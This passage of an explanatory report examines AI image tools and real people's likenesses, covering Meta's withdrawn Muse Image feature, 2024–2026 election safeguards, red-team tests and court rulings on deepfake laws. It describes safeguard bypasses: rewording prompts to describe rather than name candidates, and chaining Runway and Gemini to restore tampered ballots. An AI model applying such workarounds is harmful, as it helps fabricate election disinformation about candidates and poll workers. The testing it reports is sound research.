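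This differed slightly from an upload edit because Meta AI fetched the photos itself. As with an upload, the model received a face it may not have learned in training, so users could depict a neighbour as easily as a senator. A username was also more precise than a name, because it belongs to only one account. Face labels in Google Photos work in a similar way within a user's own album, whereas Muse Image let users draw on photos of strangers.

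The feature included adults' public accounts by default and excluded private accounts and those of under-18s, according to Music Business Worldwide. Instagram did not notify people when someone used their photos this way, although FindLaw points out that the app may notify them when another account directly reuses a post.

To opt out, a user had to open Instagram's settings, choose "Sharing and reuse", find the section about reuse on Instagram and with Meta's AI features, and turn off two switches, one for posts and one for reels. The posts switch also covered the profile photo, according to Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026). MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that Meta was still rolling out the switches, so some people could not yet see them. Kanchwala's *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s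 AI Image Tool* (2026) reported complaints that a switch had turned itself back on. Neither opting out nor making the account private deleted pictures that people had already made.

Meta could enforce this opt-out far more easily than OpenAI can enforce its opt-out list on uploads, because it only had to check a setting when somebody typed a username. But the setting covered only the person's own account, so someone who had opted out could presumably still appear through a friend's open account, an employer's or a fan page. Meta also excluded accounts held by under-18s, but Ticong noted that it did not explain what would happen to a child in an adult's public post.

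### Public accounts and public figures

Anyone can view a public Instagram account, whether it belongs to a film star with fans or a shopkeeper who wants customers to find the shop. Muse Image treated both kinds of account as available for making images. A film star with a private account got the same protection as anyone else with one, at least from requests that named that account. A Gizmodo journalist made images of friends and of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, without anyone's permission, according to Сега's *Meta разреши на ИИ да взема снимки от Instagram*, a Bulgarian news report. Google's Nano Banana Pro, by contrast, had refused requests involving famous faces in a small test.

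Using the account setting has two advantages. As with OpenAI's list, the company did not have to judge who was important, and people choose the setting themselves, which loosely resembles the voluntary exposure that counted in *Gertz*. But a shopkeeper who keeps an account public so customers can see the opening hours has not entered a public controversy. By making the account private, the shopkeeper would also lose business and a way to answer false claims, as Steven Grove did from his gun shop's page.

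Meta already had a much narrower definition of a public figure for moderating posts. Its *Bullying and Harassment* policy counts state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021) proposed counting losing candidates for up to 30 days after the election. A local councillor falls outside the current definition unless they have over a million followers or receive substantial news coverage.

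| Person | US defamation law | Meta's harassment policy | Muse Image, July 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator with an open account | Public official | Public figure | Available unless the senator opted out |
| Local councillor with an open account | Public official | Usually a private individual | Available unless the councillor opted out |
| Shopkeeper with an open account | Usually a private individual | Usually a private individual | Available unless the shopkeeper opted out |
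| Film star with a private account | Public figure | Public figure | Not available through that account |

The harassment policy protects the neighbour more than the senator, as defamation law does. It bars derogatory sexualised images of anyone, including digitally altered ones. Private adults can also have "unwanted manipulated imagery" removed, but they must report it themselves. People who are known mainly for activism or journalism, or who became famous involuntarily, get some of the extra protections but not this one. The neighbour could ask Meta to remove a fake arrest picture from Instagram, but the senator would need to find another rule it broke.

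A neighbour can report only a picture they know about, and Muse Image did not notify them that one existed. The harassment policy covers what people post, not what they generate. In its two launch announcements, Meta set no separate rule for generating images of public figures.

The opt-out also gave politicians limited power to block AI images of themselves. Allegra Spender, an independent member of Australia's federal parliament, objected to the feature and immediately opted out, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Spender's stated concern was that photos were open to "AI generation by anyone", which would worry most users. But a politician could also have opted out to stop voters from using the account's photos for satire. This would have limited satire only slightly, since voters could still save an official portrait and upload it.

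### Three days of objections

Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a Hollywood talent agency whose clients include Tom Cruise and Beyoncé, objected on July 8. It called on Meta to make protection "the default on Muse Image, not the exception", and to let individuals opt in. It also wanted people to be able to set conditions, track how others used their likeness and prevent false endorsements. Its demands covered creative work as well as faces. Digital Camera World's *Instagram’s controversial AI won’t just copy your face* reports that a tester found Muse Image could copy a photographer's style when given the name of the photographer's account.

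Meta defended the feature that day, saying it had built in strong controls "from day one", excluded private accounts and under-18s, and let adults opt out "with just a couple clicks" (International Business Times Australia, *Meta Disables New Muse AI Image Generator After Backlash*).

On July 9, SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had dealt with OpenAI over Bryan Cranston's likeness, posted opt-out instructions for its members and all other Instagram users. The union considered anything short of a clear and conspicuous opt-in unacceptable and called the launch an "utter miscalculation of public sentiment", according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

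According to the Hungarian news site 444, Thorin Klosowski, a privacy specialist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), argued that Muse Image put photos people had been posting for years to a completely new use, one that hardly anyone could have had in mind when joining Instagram. Klosowski also wanted an opt-in, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*.

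Klosowski's argument is harder for Meta to answer than a complaint about inconvenient settings, because even a perfectly designed setting helps only people who know about the new use. Someone who stopped using Instagram years ago might never open the settings again, and an account holder who has died can't. Making a photo public also doesn't mean agreeing to let anyone put the person in a different scene.

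Meta had a reasonable defense that the feature did not create a new ability, since anyone could already save a public photo and upload it to an image generator. Times Leader's *Meta abandons its AI-generating tool, but public-safety guardrails are needed*, a commentary critical of the launch, concedes this and adds that Instagram's terms license the company to modify users' posts and make derivative works. But the licence comes from the account holder, who may not be the person in the photo. The surge in Grok's edits suggests that making misuse easier also matters, since people had long been able to alter photos with other tools.

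Meta also defended the tool by telling Axios that it had protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people" (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). Software can detect violence or nudity in an image, but defamation is much harder to detect because it depends on whether the implied claim is false. To refuse a picture of a neighbour in handcuffs as defamatory, the tool would need information about whether the arrest had happened. Meta's technical announcement, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), ranks the model's image quality against competitors' but gives no test results for these protections.

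Public Citizen, the consumer group that had wanted Sora 2 withdrawn, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI division, told Axios that the company was considering what to do next. Meta dropped the feature on the afternoon of July 10, admitting it had "missed the mark".

### What Meta withdrew and what it kept

News reports disagreed about how much Meta had removed. International Business Times Australia wrote that Meta had disabled the Muse Image generator, and Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, wrote that it was gone from both Instagram and the Meta AI app. CAA may have added to the confusion by praising Meta for removing "the Muse Image feature".

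Meta removed only the ability to name public Instagram accounts. In its update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company called this "one way" to generate images and still described the model as available. Fox Business and Moon (2026), in *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*, correctly reported that only this feature was removed. Meta also still lists Muse Image on its developer website, next to models it released later. The company did not announce what would happen to the pictures people had made during the three days.

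Users can still upload photos for Muse Image to edit. Meta suggests erasing a stranger from the background, restoring an old family picture, trying out hairstyles or combining a selfie with a holiday photo. The model can also combine people, clothes and places from several pictures into one scene. Most of Meta's examples involve users and their families, but neither launch announcement requires the people in an uploaded photo to have agreed. A user could therefore still save the shopkeeper's picture from Instagram and upload it, though the content filters might block some edits.

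Images made in the Meta AI app or on its website carry Content Seal, an invisible watermark designed to survive cropping and screenshots. The watermark could help the shopkeeper prove that a picture came from Meta's AI, but it can't show whether anyone gave permission.

Meta also offers an opt-in feature that looks very similar to the one it withdrew. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that people can photograph themselves in the Meta AI app or in Vibes, Meta's app for AI videos, and choose who may depict them. The options and controls are much the same as those for Sora's cameos. To depict someone, a permitted user types an @ sign and the person's username, much as with the July feature. Unlike the July feature, this one notifies people when somebody posts an image or video that includes them.

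### Why performers got results, and what other users could do

CAA could raise its concerns directly with Meta on behalf of clients with enormous audiences. By the next day, SAG-AFTRA was telling its members what to do. Origo's *Akkora cirkusz lett a Meta AI-képgenerátorból, hogy töröltek benne valamit* (2026), a Hungarian article that relies on the journalist Dylan Byers of Puck, reports that CAA's protest was a major factor in Meta's decision, though Meta mentioned only "feedback".

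Meta's plans probably also contributed to its decision to remove the feature. It intended to offer Muse Image to advertisers within weeks, and a dispute about false endorsements would have been a bad start. It also had little to give up, since it could remove one feature and keep the model. X took 16 days to restrict Grok's edits after launching its one-click feature, even though the harm was much worse. Most of the victims in that case were probably not famous, but the two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that Meta acted faster because celebrities were involved.

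CAA had a business interest in the outcome. It charges clients to scan their likenesses and store them in an archive, and the clients can then license the digital copies. A client's permission is worth more when companies have to ask for it. But CAA's demand covered every individual, so private individuals without agents gained the same protection as celebrities such as Tom Cruise.

Ordinary users had some influence. A video by the content creator Barrett Pall explaining how to opt out drew more than 1.5 million views on Instagram, according to International Business Times Australia. Users also complained on Reddit, and the EFF and Public Citizen took up a case that applied to people whether or not they were famous. Sharing instructions probably did more than opting out quietly, because it helped protect other people and showed Meta how many people objected.

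A single complaint can achieve much less. Neal Shah, who runs the caregiving company CareYaya, told Fox Business that AI-generated ads had used his likeness to sell supplements to people worried about dementia. He repeatedly reported the ads to Meta, but they stayed up. They had no reported connection to Muse Image, but a shopkeeper who found a fake endorsement would also have had to start by reporting it to Meta.

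Users in Europe could also have complained to a privacy regulator. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* reported that the setting was already on in France and predicted that European privacy law would cause trouble for Meta. Users don't need an agent or a large following to file such a complaint, but a regulator would have been unlikely to act within three days.

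## Election rules for images of candidates, from 2024 to the 2026 US midterms

Meta withdrew its Instagram feature four months before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Elections had already led some developers to treat a few politicians differently. In 2024, several image tools refused, at least some of the time, to depict presidential candidates. By 2026, OpenAI allowed pictures of candidates and had introduced a separate rule for pictures of voting.

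### What image tools refused in 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI said its image model DALL·E would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. After the vote, OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before Election Day, ChatGPT had rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

In March 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested 40 prompts on each of four tools: ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half the prompts were for images of Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half were for images of election fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers also tried to get around the safeguards by rewording prompts, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. The tools produced images in 41% of the 160 runs. One image showed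 police leading Trump away in handcuffs, according to the BBC's *AI can be easily used to make fake election photos*.

Reuters' *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation* reports that ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request for an image of a candidate. However, all four tools were vulnerable to the requests about voting, which can produce images that a filter for politicians would not detect, such as ballots in a rubbish bin.

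Midjourney did worst, producing misleading images in 65% of its runs. Its founder promised changes for the election, but *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found it still made misleading images of American and European politicians despite a new policy. By August, Midjourney was blocking all requests for Biden and Trump, according to Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*. They mention only those two names, and Biden had already left the race.

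### What a count of refusals can show

OpenAI's figure of 250,000 works out at more than 8,000 refusals a day, so many people evidently wanted pictures of the candidates, but it gives little indication of why. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024) called them requests for "deepfake images", but OpenAI had referred only to images. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI fakes circulating that September included one of Harris with a moustache, dressed as a communist. ChatGPT's rule applied to any picture of a candidate, so the total would include requests for jokes like that as well as for realistic pictures of a candidate's arrest.

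OpenAI also counted requests rather than people, so a user who reworded a refused request nine times may have added ten to the total. The figure excludes requests that got through, which are needed to calculate how often the safeguards failed.

A count of refusals can also miss most of the requests that a system fails to fulfil. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) tested three image generators with 400 prompts based on 200 news headlines about eight politicians. Each prompt asked for a photograph. The researchers sent every generator all 400 prompts each week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November.

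OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked 1,227 of the 7,200 requests, or 17%. OpenAI's usual rewriting of prompts removed the politicians' names from about 99% of the rest. Refusals therefore made up about a sixth of the requests in which OpenAI kept a politician's name from reaching the image model. That fraction may not apply to the 250,000, because the researchers used OpenAI's service for developers, whereas ChatGPT could also refuse a request itself.

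The refusals were also inconsistent. The researchers tested two wordings of each prompt, and when OpenAI blocked one, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. StarryAI, a smaller art-focused service, blocked none of the prompts.

Stability AI blocked almost no prompts until two weeks before the 2024 election. It then began refusing about 64% of them, with no clear change in its policy, and continued until two weeks after the vote. It blocked 96% of prompts about the four people on the presidential tickets, compared with 31.5% for the other politicians in the study. Those other politicians included Biden, who was still president, so the company seems to have based the stricter rule on candidacy rather than fame.

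### OpenAI's rules for 2026

The midterms were the first nationwide US elections after OpenAI lifted its ban on depicting adult public figures in March 2025. Candidates could opt out of being depicted, but ChatGPT no longer refused a request just because it named a candidate. The rules in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mostly concern what users do with the company's tools. Users may not interfere with elections, discourage people from voting or deceive anyone about the origin of AI-generated content.

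OpenAI also bans "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use its tools for work that people direct, such as planning, translation and everyday writing. The announcement doesn't specify how many images count as "scaled". The ban presumably covers a committee that generates a thousand attack images but not a school board candidate who makes one poster, and it is unclear how it applies to the many campaigns in between.

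OpenAI attaches two kinds of provenance marks to its images to help people check where a picture came from. C2PA is a standard for signed metadata, which can record details about how an image was made, while SynthID is an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. OpenAI also offers a preview of a public tool that looks for both. The marks help only if somebody checks for them, and a voter who gets a fake picture of a candidate in a printed mailer is unlikely to photograph it and upload it to a verification site.

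On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI announced a stylization rule for ChatGPT. When a request would depict election interference or might discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic image. OpenAI aims to reduce the risk that people will mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence while leaving room for social commentary.

The rule depends on the scene, regardless of who is in it. ChatGPT should draw a senator stuffing ballots into a drop box as a cartoon, and do the same for a neighbour or an invented person. It doesn't have to recognise anyone to apply the rule, which avoids the main weakness of a rule based on status. The rule also addresses a 2024 finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that all four tools were more vulnerable to scenes of voting than some of them were to images of candidates.

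The new rule is more permissive than OpenAI's earlier practice in one respect. In August 2024, ChatGPT refused outright to show someone stuffing a ballot drop box, according to Michigan Public (2024). A Tom's Guide reporter later asked for a photorealistic image of much the same scene, and ChatGPT drew an illustration (*ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes*, 2026). A second request for realism produced a better illustration.

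### Three requests under these rules

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a cartoon of a Senate candidate as a king, with a crown and a throne. The picture shows no voting, and nobody is likely to take it for a photograph, so the election rules don't prohibit it unless a campaign mass-produces it. The candidate could still prevent it by opting out. If the user uploads the candidate's portrait as a starting point, a literal reading of OpenAI's separate rule on consent for uploads would forbid the cartoon.

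A user might instead ask for a photorealistic picture of police arresting the same candidate. This is much more likely to mislead voters, but it isn't clear that the picture should be stylized, because an arrest isn't normally a scene of election interference. One could argue that it counts as interference because a fake arrest on the eve of an election might discourage the candidate's supporters from voting, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether that is enough. If the police are arresting the candidate beside a pile of stolen ballots, the picture depicts election interference and should become a cartoon.

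The bans on election interference and on deception about AI content could both apply to the plain arrest image, depending on how the user posts it. Posting it as news breaks the rules, but posting it with an obvious joke and a label may not, and ChatGPT can't predict which the user will do.

The third request is for a photorealistic picture of a burning ballot box. Stylization covers this request most clearly, even though the picture shows no candidate and perhaps no person. This probably does little harm, since a cartoon of a burning ballot box still makes a point about threats to voting. But an election office that wanted a realistic picture for staff training would also get a cartoon. The announcement makes no exception for edits to uploaded images, so a news editor who asked ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of a burnt ballot box could in theory get a drawing back.

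ChatGPT's stylization rule covers images about voting procedures, which is an odd priority if the main concern is deception about candidates. Two pictures that Stacy Garrity, a Republican running for governor of Pennsylvania, posted in October 2025 show the gap. One was a cartoonish image of the governor, Josh Shapiro, with a to-do list on which he had booked a fundraiser but not finished the state budget. The other realistically showed Shapiro in front of the Hollywood sign, holding a placard that read "Newsom Shapiro 2028". According to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025), some of Garrity's images could fool a casual viewer. WPSU doesn't identify the tool used to make them, but ChatGPT's rule would not have turned the Hollywood picture into a cartoon, because the picture has nothing to do with voting procedures.

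### NewsGuard's test of Nano Banana Pro

Soon after Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson tested it for NewsGuard with 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations. For each claim, they wrote a short prompt asking for a matching image.

The model illustrated all 30 claims on the first attempt. Nine of the prompts involved public figures, including Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and the model depicted them every time. It sometimes added convincing, unrequested details. When asked for a fake MSNBC broadcast, for example, it included the face of a real presenter, Nicolle Wallace.

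One claim, directly about an election, alleged that unauthorised people had gone through a ballot drop box in Pima County, Arizona, and the model produced a picture of them doing it. NewsGuard chose only claims that suited an image, so the perfect score doesn't mean the model would illustrate every falsehood. The pictures carried a visible watermark, but NewsGuard found that users could easily crop it out. Google asked to see the images and then did not comment.

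These results seem to conflict with the test described earlier, in which the same model refused all ten uploaded photographs of public figures. NewsGuard typed its requests, while the other researchers uploaded photographs, and Google may check uploaded faces more strictly than names. Hillary Grigonis found the opposite with an earlier model. Google could also have changed its filters between the tests. A candidate therefore can't predict from one test how Gemini will treat the next request.

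### The Brennan Center's repeated test

From February to August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, asked popular AI tools to make deceptive pictures, video and audio about elections. The requested content included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. Every tool produced convincing false content. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the researchers repeated the image requests on six generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company.

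That company was OpenAI. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes how three of the tools changed:

| Tool | First round | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes of election fraud | Consistently drew cartoons |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No longer did so |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

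ChatGPT's safeguards also depended on the version. In the first round, a slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark labeling it as fictional, and it refused to remove the watermark. The fast version removed the watermark on request. By October, the fast version drew the memo as a cartoon, and the slower one refused to make it at all.

Runway, a company best known for AI video, responded to a request to show someone tampering with mail ballots by making the scene with ordinary mail instead. The researchers then uploaded that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. This upload edit shows how one developer's safeguard can fail when another developer's tool will add what the first left out. A user could presumably try the same thing with one of ChatGPT's cartoons by asking a different editor to make it photorealistic.

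Ahmed also reports that the researchers received this response from Grok: "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." This is weak evidence of what xAI forbids, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own company's rules. Ahmed's recommendation doesn't depend on it. He wants developers to treat elections as a category that needs extra caution, and in some cases to refuse a request outright instead of changing one detail.

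Most chatbots also failed to identify AI-generated pictures, including some they had made themselves. They failed again in a test after a California law on AI transparency took effect. Asking a chatbot is therefore a poor way to check whether a photograph of a candidate is real.

### The gap that remained for candidates

ChatGPT's new rule suits the Brennan Center's examples well, since they are mostly scenes of voting and forged documents. NewsGuard instead asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for 20 incriminating pictures of particular candidates for Congress, ten Democrats and ten Republicans, and received 16, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed Ashley Hinson, the Republican Senate candidate in Iowa, at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met.

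With so few requests, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%, but even 60% is high. OpenAI replied that it prohibits using its tools to interfere in elections and takes action against users who try. That approach relies on catching users after the tool has made the picture.

NewsGuard's result is very different from OpenAI's own, in which fewer than 2% of prompts in the category that includes fabricated depictions of real people produced a forbidden image. The two results can both be right, because NewsGuard counted any picture that showed the false scene as a failure, whereas OpenAI counts only images that break its content rules and may not classify a picture of a candidate at a party as a violation. Infobae suggests that NewsGuard's findings also differ from the Brennan Center's because NewsGuard asked about real people and used the newest generator.

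In its December report, *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), NewsGuard found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers that spread false claims about European leaders.

### What other developers publish

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that, by June 2026, only those three companies had published statements on generative AI in that year's elections. In October, *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared the leading companies' rules and found that the gaps were still large.

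Google has not announced a ban on depicting candidates. Its general AI policy forbids misleading claims about democratic processes if they are meant to deceive, so, like OpenAI's rules, it depends on the user's purpose. Google also requires advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or AI-altered content, but that rule applies only to ads and doesn't cover a picture that a user makes in Gemini and posts elsewhere.

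Prem and Kshirsagar found no election policy specific to Meta AI. Meta does attach C2PA information to posts and ads, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that said they were working to prevent misleading election deepfakes. xAI's sister platform X labels some posts that interfere with elections, but this also applies to publication rather than editing.

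In 2024, Midjourney blocked images of Biden and Trump, and Microsoft's tool blocked every attempt to create images of candidates in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Both tools have changed a great deal since then, so these results are not a reliable guide to how they work now. Microsoft also launched a website that year where candidates and campaigns could report deepfakes, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* (2024).

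Restrictions are also inconsistent outside elections. Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review describes the companies' rules as a patchwork.

### Whether edited pictures affected the midterms

AI images were common in the campaign. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Only about a quarter of the ads disclosed the use of AI, according to Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn’t Believing* (2026). The project's researchers wrote in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026)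 that Republican candidates and groups had sponsored 80% of the almost 170 ads in an earlier count.

Those totals cover much more than altered photographs of candidates. Many of the ads were videos, and some used AI only to improve the visuals or add a crowd. The totals also show how much campaigns spent, which is a poor measure of how many voters changed their minds.

The best-known claim that an AI ad affected a race comes from Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who lost his primary in May. A conservative political action committee had run an AI video of Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar. Jenkins (2026) reports in *State AI deepfake laws face first big test in 2026 midterm elections* that Massie considered the ad a factor in his defeat and "very effective on the Boomers". The ad carried a disclaimer that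 it was satirical and made with AI, so if Massie is right, the label did not cancel its effect. But losing candidates can't easily tell which ads lost them votes, and a group supporting Massie had also run an AI ad against the winner, Ed Gallrein.

Straight Arrow's *The AI campaign season is here* describes a mailer that John Cornyn's campaign sent voters before the Republican Senate run-off in Texas. Its photorealistic pictures showed Ken Paxton eating ice cream with Ocasio-Cortez and cycling with Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader. Paxton won the nomination anyway, though he might have won by more without the mailer.

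NewsGuard identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms between February and October. Only 23% of them, about seven, used images fabricated with AI. Image tools' rules could not have prevented the rest, which people spread by other means.

There is good evidence that voters saw fake pictures of candidates, but none that the pictures decided a race. The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* also describes the pictures' effect on voting as unclear. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, found that similar fears in 2024 were exaggerated. Since then, though, the technology has become more realistic and campaigns use it far more. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell quoted by the Straits Times, warns that voters who know how easily anyone can fake a picture might dismiss genuine ones too. That damage would not show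 up in the result of any particular race.

It is even harder to tell whether the developers' rules made a difference. News reports rarely identify the tool behind a fake, and a campaign that gets a cartoon from ChatGPT can try another service. Greene and colleagues point out that openly available models have no safeguards or ones that are easy to remove, although most people lack the skill or hardware to adapt such a model.

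### Poll workers and local candidates

The accord that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed in 2024 covered deceptive images of election officials as well as candidates. Liz Howard of the Brennan Center demonstrated the danger to California legislators with a deepfake of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state (Howard, in *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*). She worried that a foreign adversary could use a fake official to give voters false instructions. Fontes, who holds statewide office, can correct a false statement on the evening news, but a volunteer who checks names at a polling station can't.

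Rules based on status are unlikely to help that volunteer. In 2024, Stability AI suddenly began blocking nearly every prompt about the presidential tickets, but it still let through most of the prompts about other politicians (a president, two governors and a senator). A candidate for county clerk would probably have had even less protection. NewsGuard's 2026 test involved candidates for Congress, so it can't show how ChatGPT treats people running for local office.

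Stylization protects poll workers in some cases. If someone uploads a snapshot of a poll worker and asks ChatGPT to show that person throwing ballots away, ChatGPT should produce a cartoon, even though it has not identified the person. Stylization is probably the most useful part of OpenAI's election rules for private individuals, because accusations against poll workers usually concern how they handled ballots.

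The protection does not cover accusations unrelated to voting, such as a fake picture of the poll worker or the county clerk candidate under arrest in a driveway. Such fakes already target people who are not famous. After the abduction of Nancy Guthrie, the mother of NBC "Today" host Savannah Guthrie, Facebook posts in early 2026 showed another of Nancy's daughters and that daughter's husband kneeling in handcuffs. A false caption said police had arrested them for Nancy's murder. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* warns that people could use similar methods to frighten voters away from the polls. Microsoft's reporting site might not have been open to a poll worker, since the company described it as a service for candidates and campaigns.

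## Court rulings on political deepfake laws and satire

Since 2024, federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have ruled against state laws on election deepfakes. Such laws must satisfy the First Amendment, whereas a developer is free to block the same images in its own tool, such as an edited photo of a senator in handcuffs. The best-known case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began with a video, but the California laws at issue covered any digitally altered image, including an edited photograph.

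### Hustler v. Falwell and cruel jokes about public figures

American legal protection for cruel parody rests largely on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Jerry Falwell was a television preacher who led the Moral Majority, a conservative political movement. In 1983, the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a fake advertisement for Campari, an Italian liqueur, copying a real campaign in which celebrities described the "first time" they drank it. The fake ad paired a photograph of Falwell with an invented interview about drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Hustler included small print at the bottom of the page telling readers not to take it seriously.

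A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the interview, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that public figures cannot recover damages for the distress a publication causes them unless the publication contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The justices had a low opinion of the advertisement, but they saw no principled way to separate it from the savage political cartoons of the nineteenth century. They also reasoned that jurors who could punish whatever they found outrageous would probably punish views they disliked.

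The decision gives much less protection to a convincing picture of an arrest that never happened, because viewers could take it as fact. It also concerns public figures, so a private individual shown in a similar fake advertisement would have a better chance of winning damages.

The Hustler advertisement complicates the argument, made in the Grok case, that sexual humiliation has no political meaning, because Hustler used a sexual joke to mock a preacher who campaigned on sexual morality. But the joke was in words beside an ordinary portrait, and satirists can still do that when an AI tool refuses to undress people in photos.

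### The Harris video and California's two laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy under the name Mr Reagan, published what sounded like a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. The narrator, speaking in an AI imitation of Harris's voice, called herself a "deep state puppet" and the "ultimate diversity hire". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video that day without mentioning that it was a parody, and it gained over 100 million views. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that it should be illegal and promised to sign a bill within weeks, according to an appeal brief by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group that represents other plaintiffs in the case.

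Newsom signed two bills on September 17, and Kohls sued within minutes, as his lawyers recount in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. Both laws targeted altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, but they applied to different people:

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | People who distribute deceptive election content | Online platforms with at least a million users in California |
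| Main duty | Not to distribute it | To remove or label it within 72 hours of a report |
| Satire | Allowed with a prescribed label | Exempt, but not defined |
| Who could sue | The government or anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
| Ruling in 2025 | Violated the First Amendment | Conflicted with Section 230, a federal law |

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer, also sued. Rickert had wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump running from the police and being forcefully arrested, but held back because of AB 2655. The case included an image very similar to the one of the senator in handcuffs.

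### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2839 provisionally in October 2024 and permanently on August 29, 2025. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he first decided how closely to examine the law. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a government restricts speech because of its subject or message. The state must then prove that it has a compelling aim and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it.

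AB 2839 applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It also treated viewpoints differently, because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. An edit that put a senator in handcuffs could have broken the law, but one that added a cheering crowd would not have. The law also set looser rules for candidates and broadcasters than for other people.

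California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Judge Mendez replied that those laws deal with actual harm, whereas AB 2839 covered content merely "reasonably likely" to cause it. Defamation law also lets only the injured person sue, while AB 2839 let any recipient of the content seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that appeared to come from President Biden and told people not to vote. But he said the state had not shown that it needed such a broad law. It could rely on existing claims for defamation, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy, or allow lawsuits only by candidates whom a fake had harmed. It could also limit the law to false statements about when, where or how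 to vote. Like ChatGPT's stylization rule, that narrower law would not clearly cover a plain picture of a candidate's arrest.

The judge also preferred counter-speech, or answering a falsehood in public instead of suppressing it. He distrusted any government's power to decide what is true, especially about its critics. The plaintiffs' expert, John Ayers, said that people cannot learn from the debunking of a fake they never see, and that banning a fake can make it more attractive.

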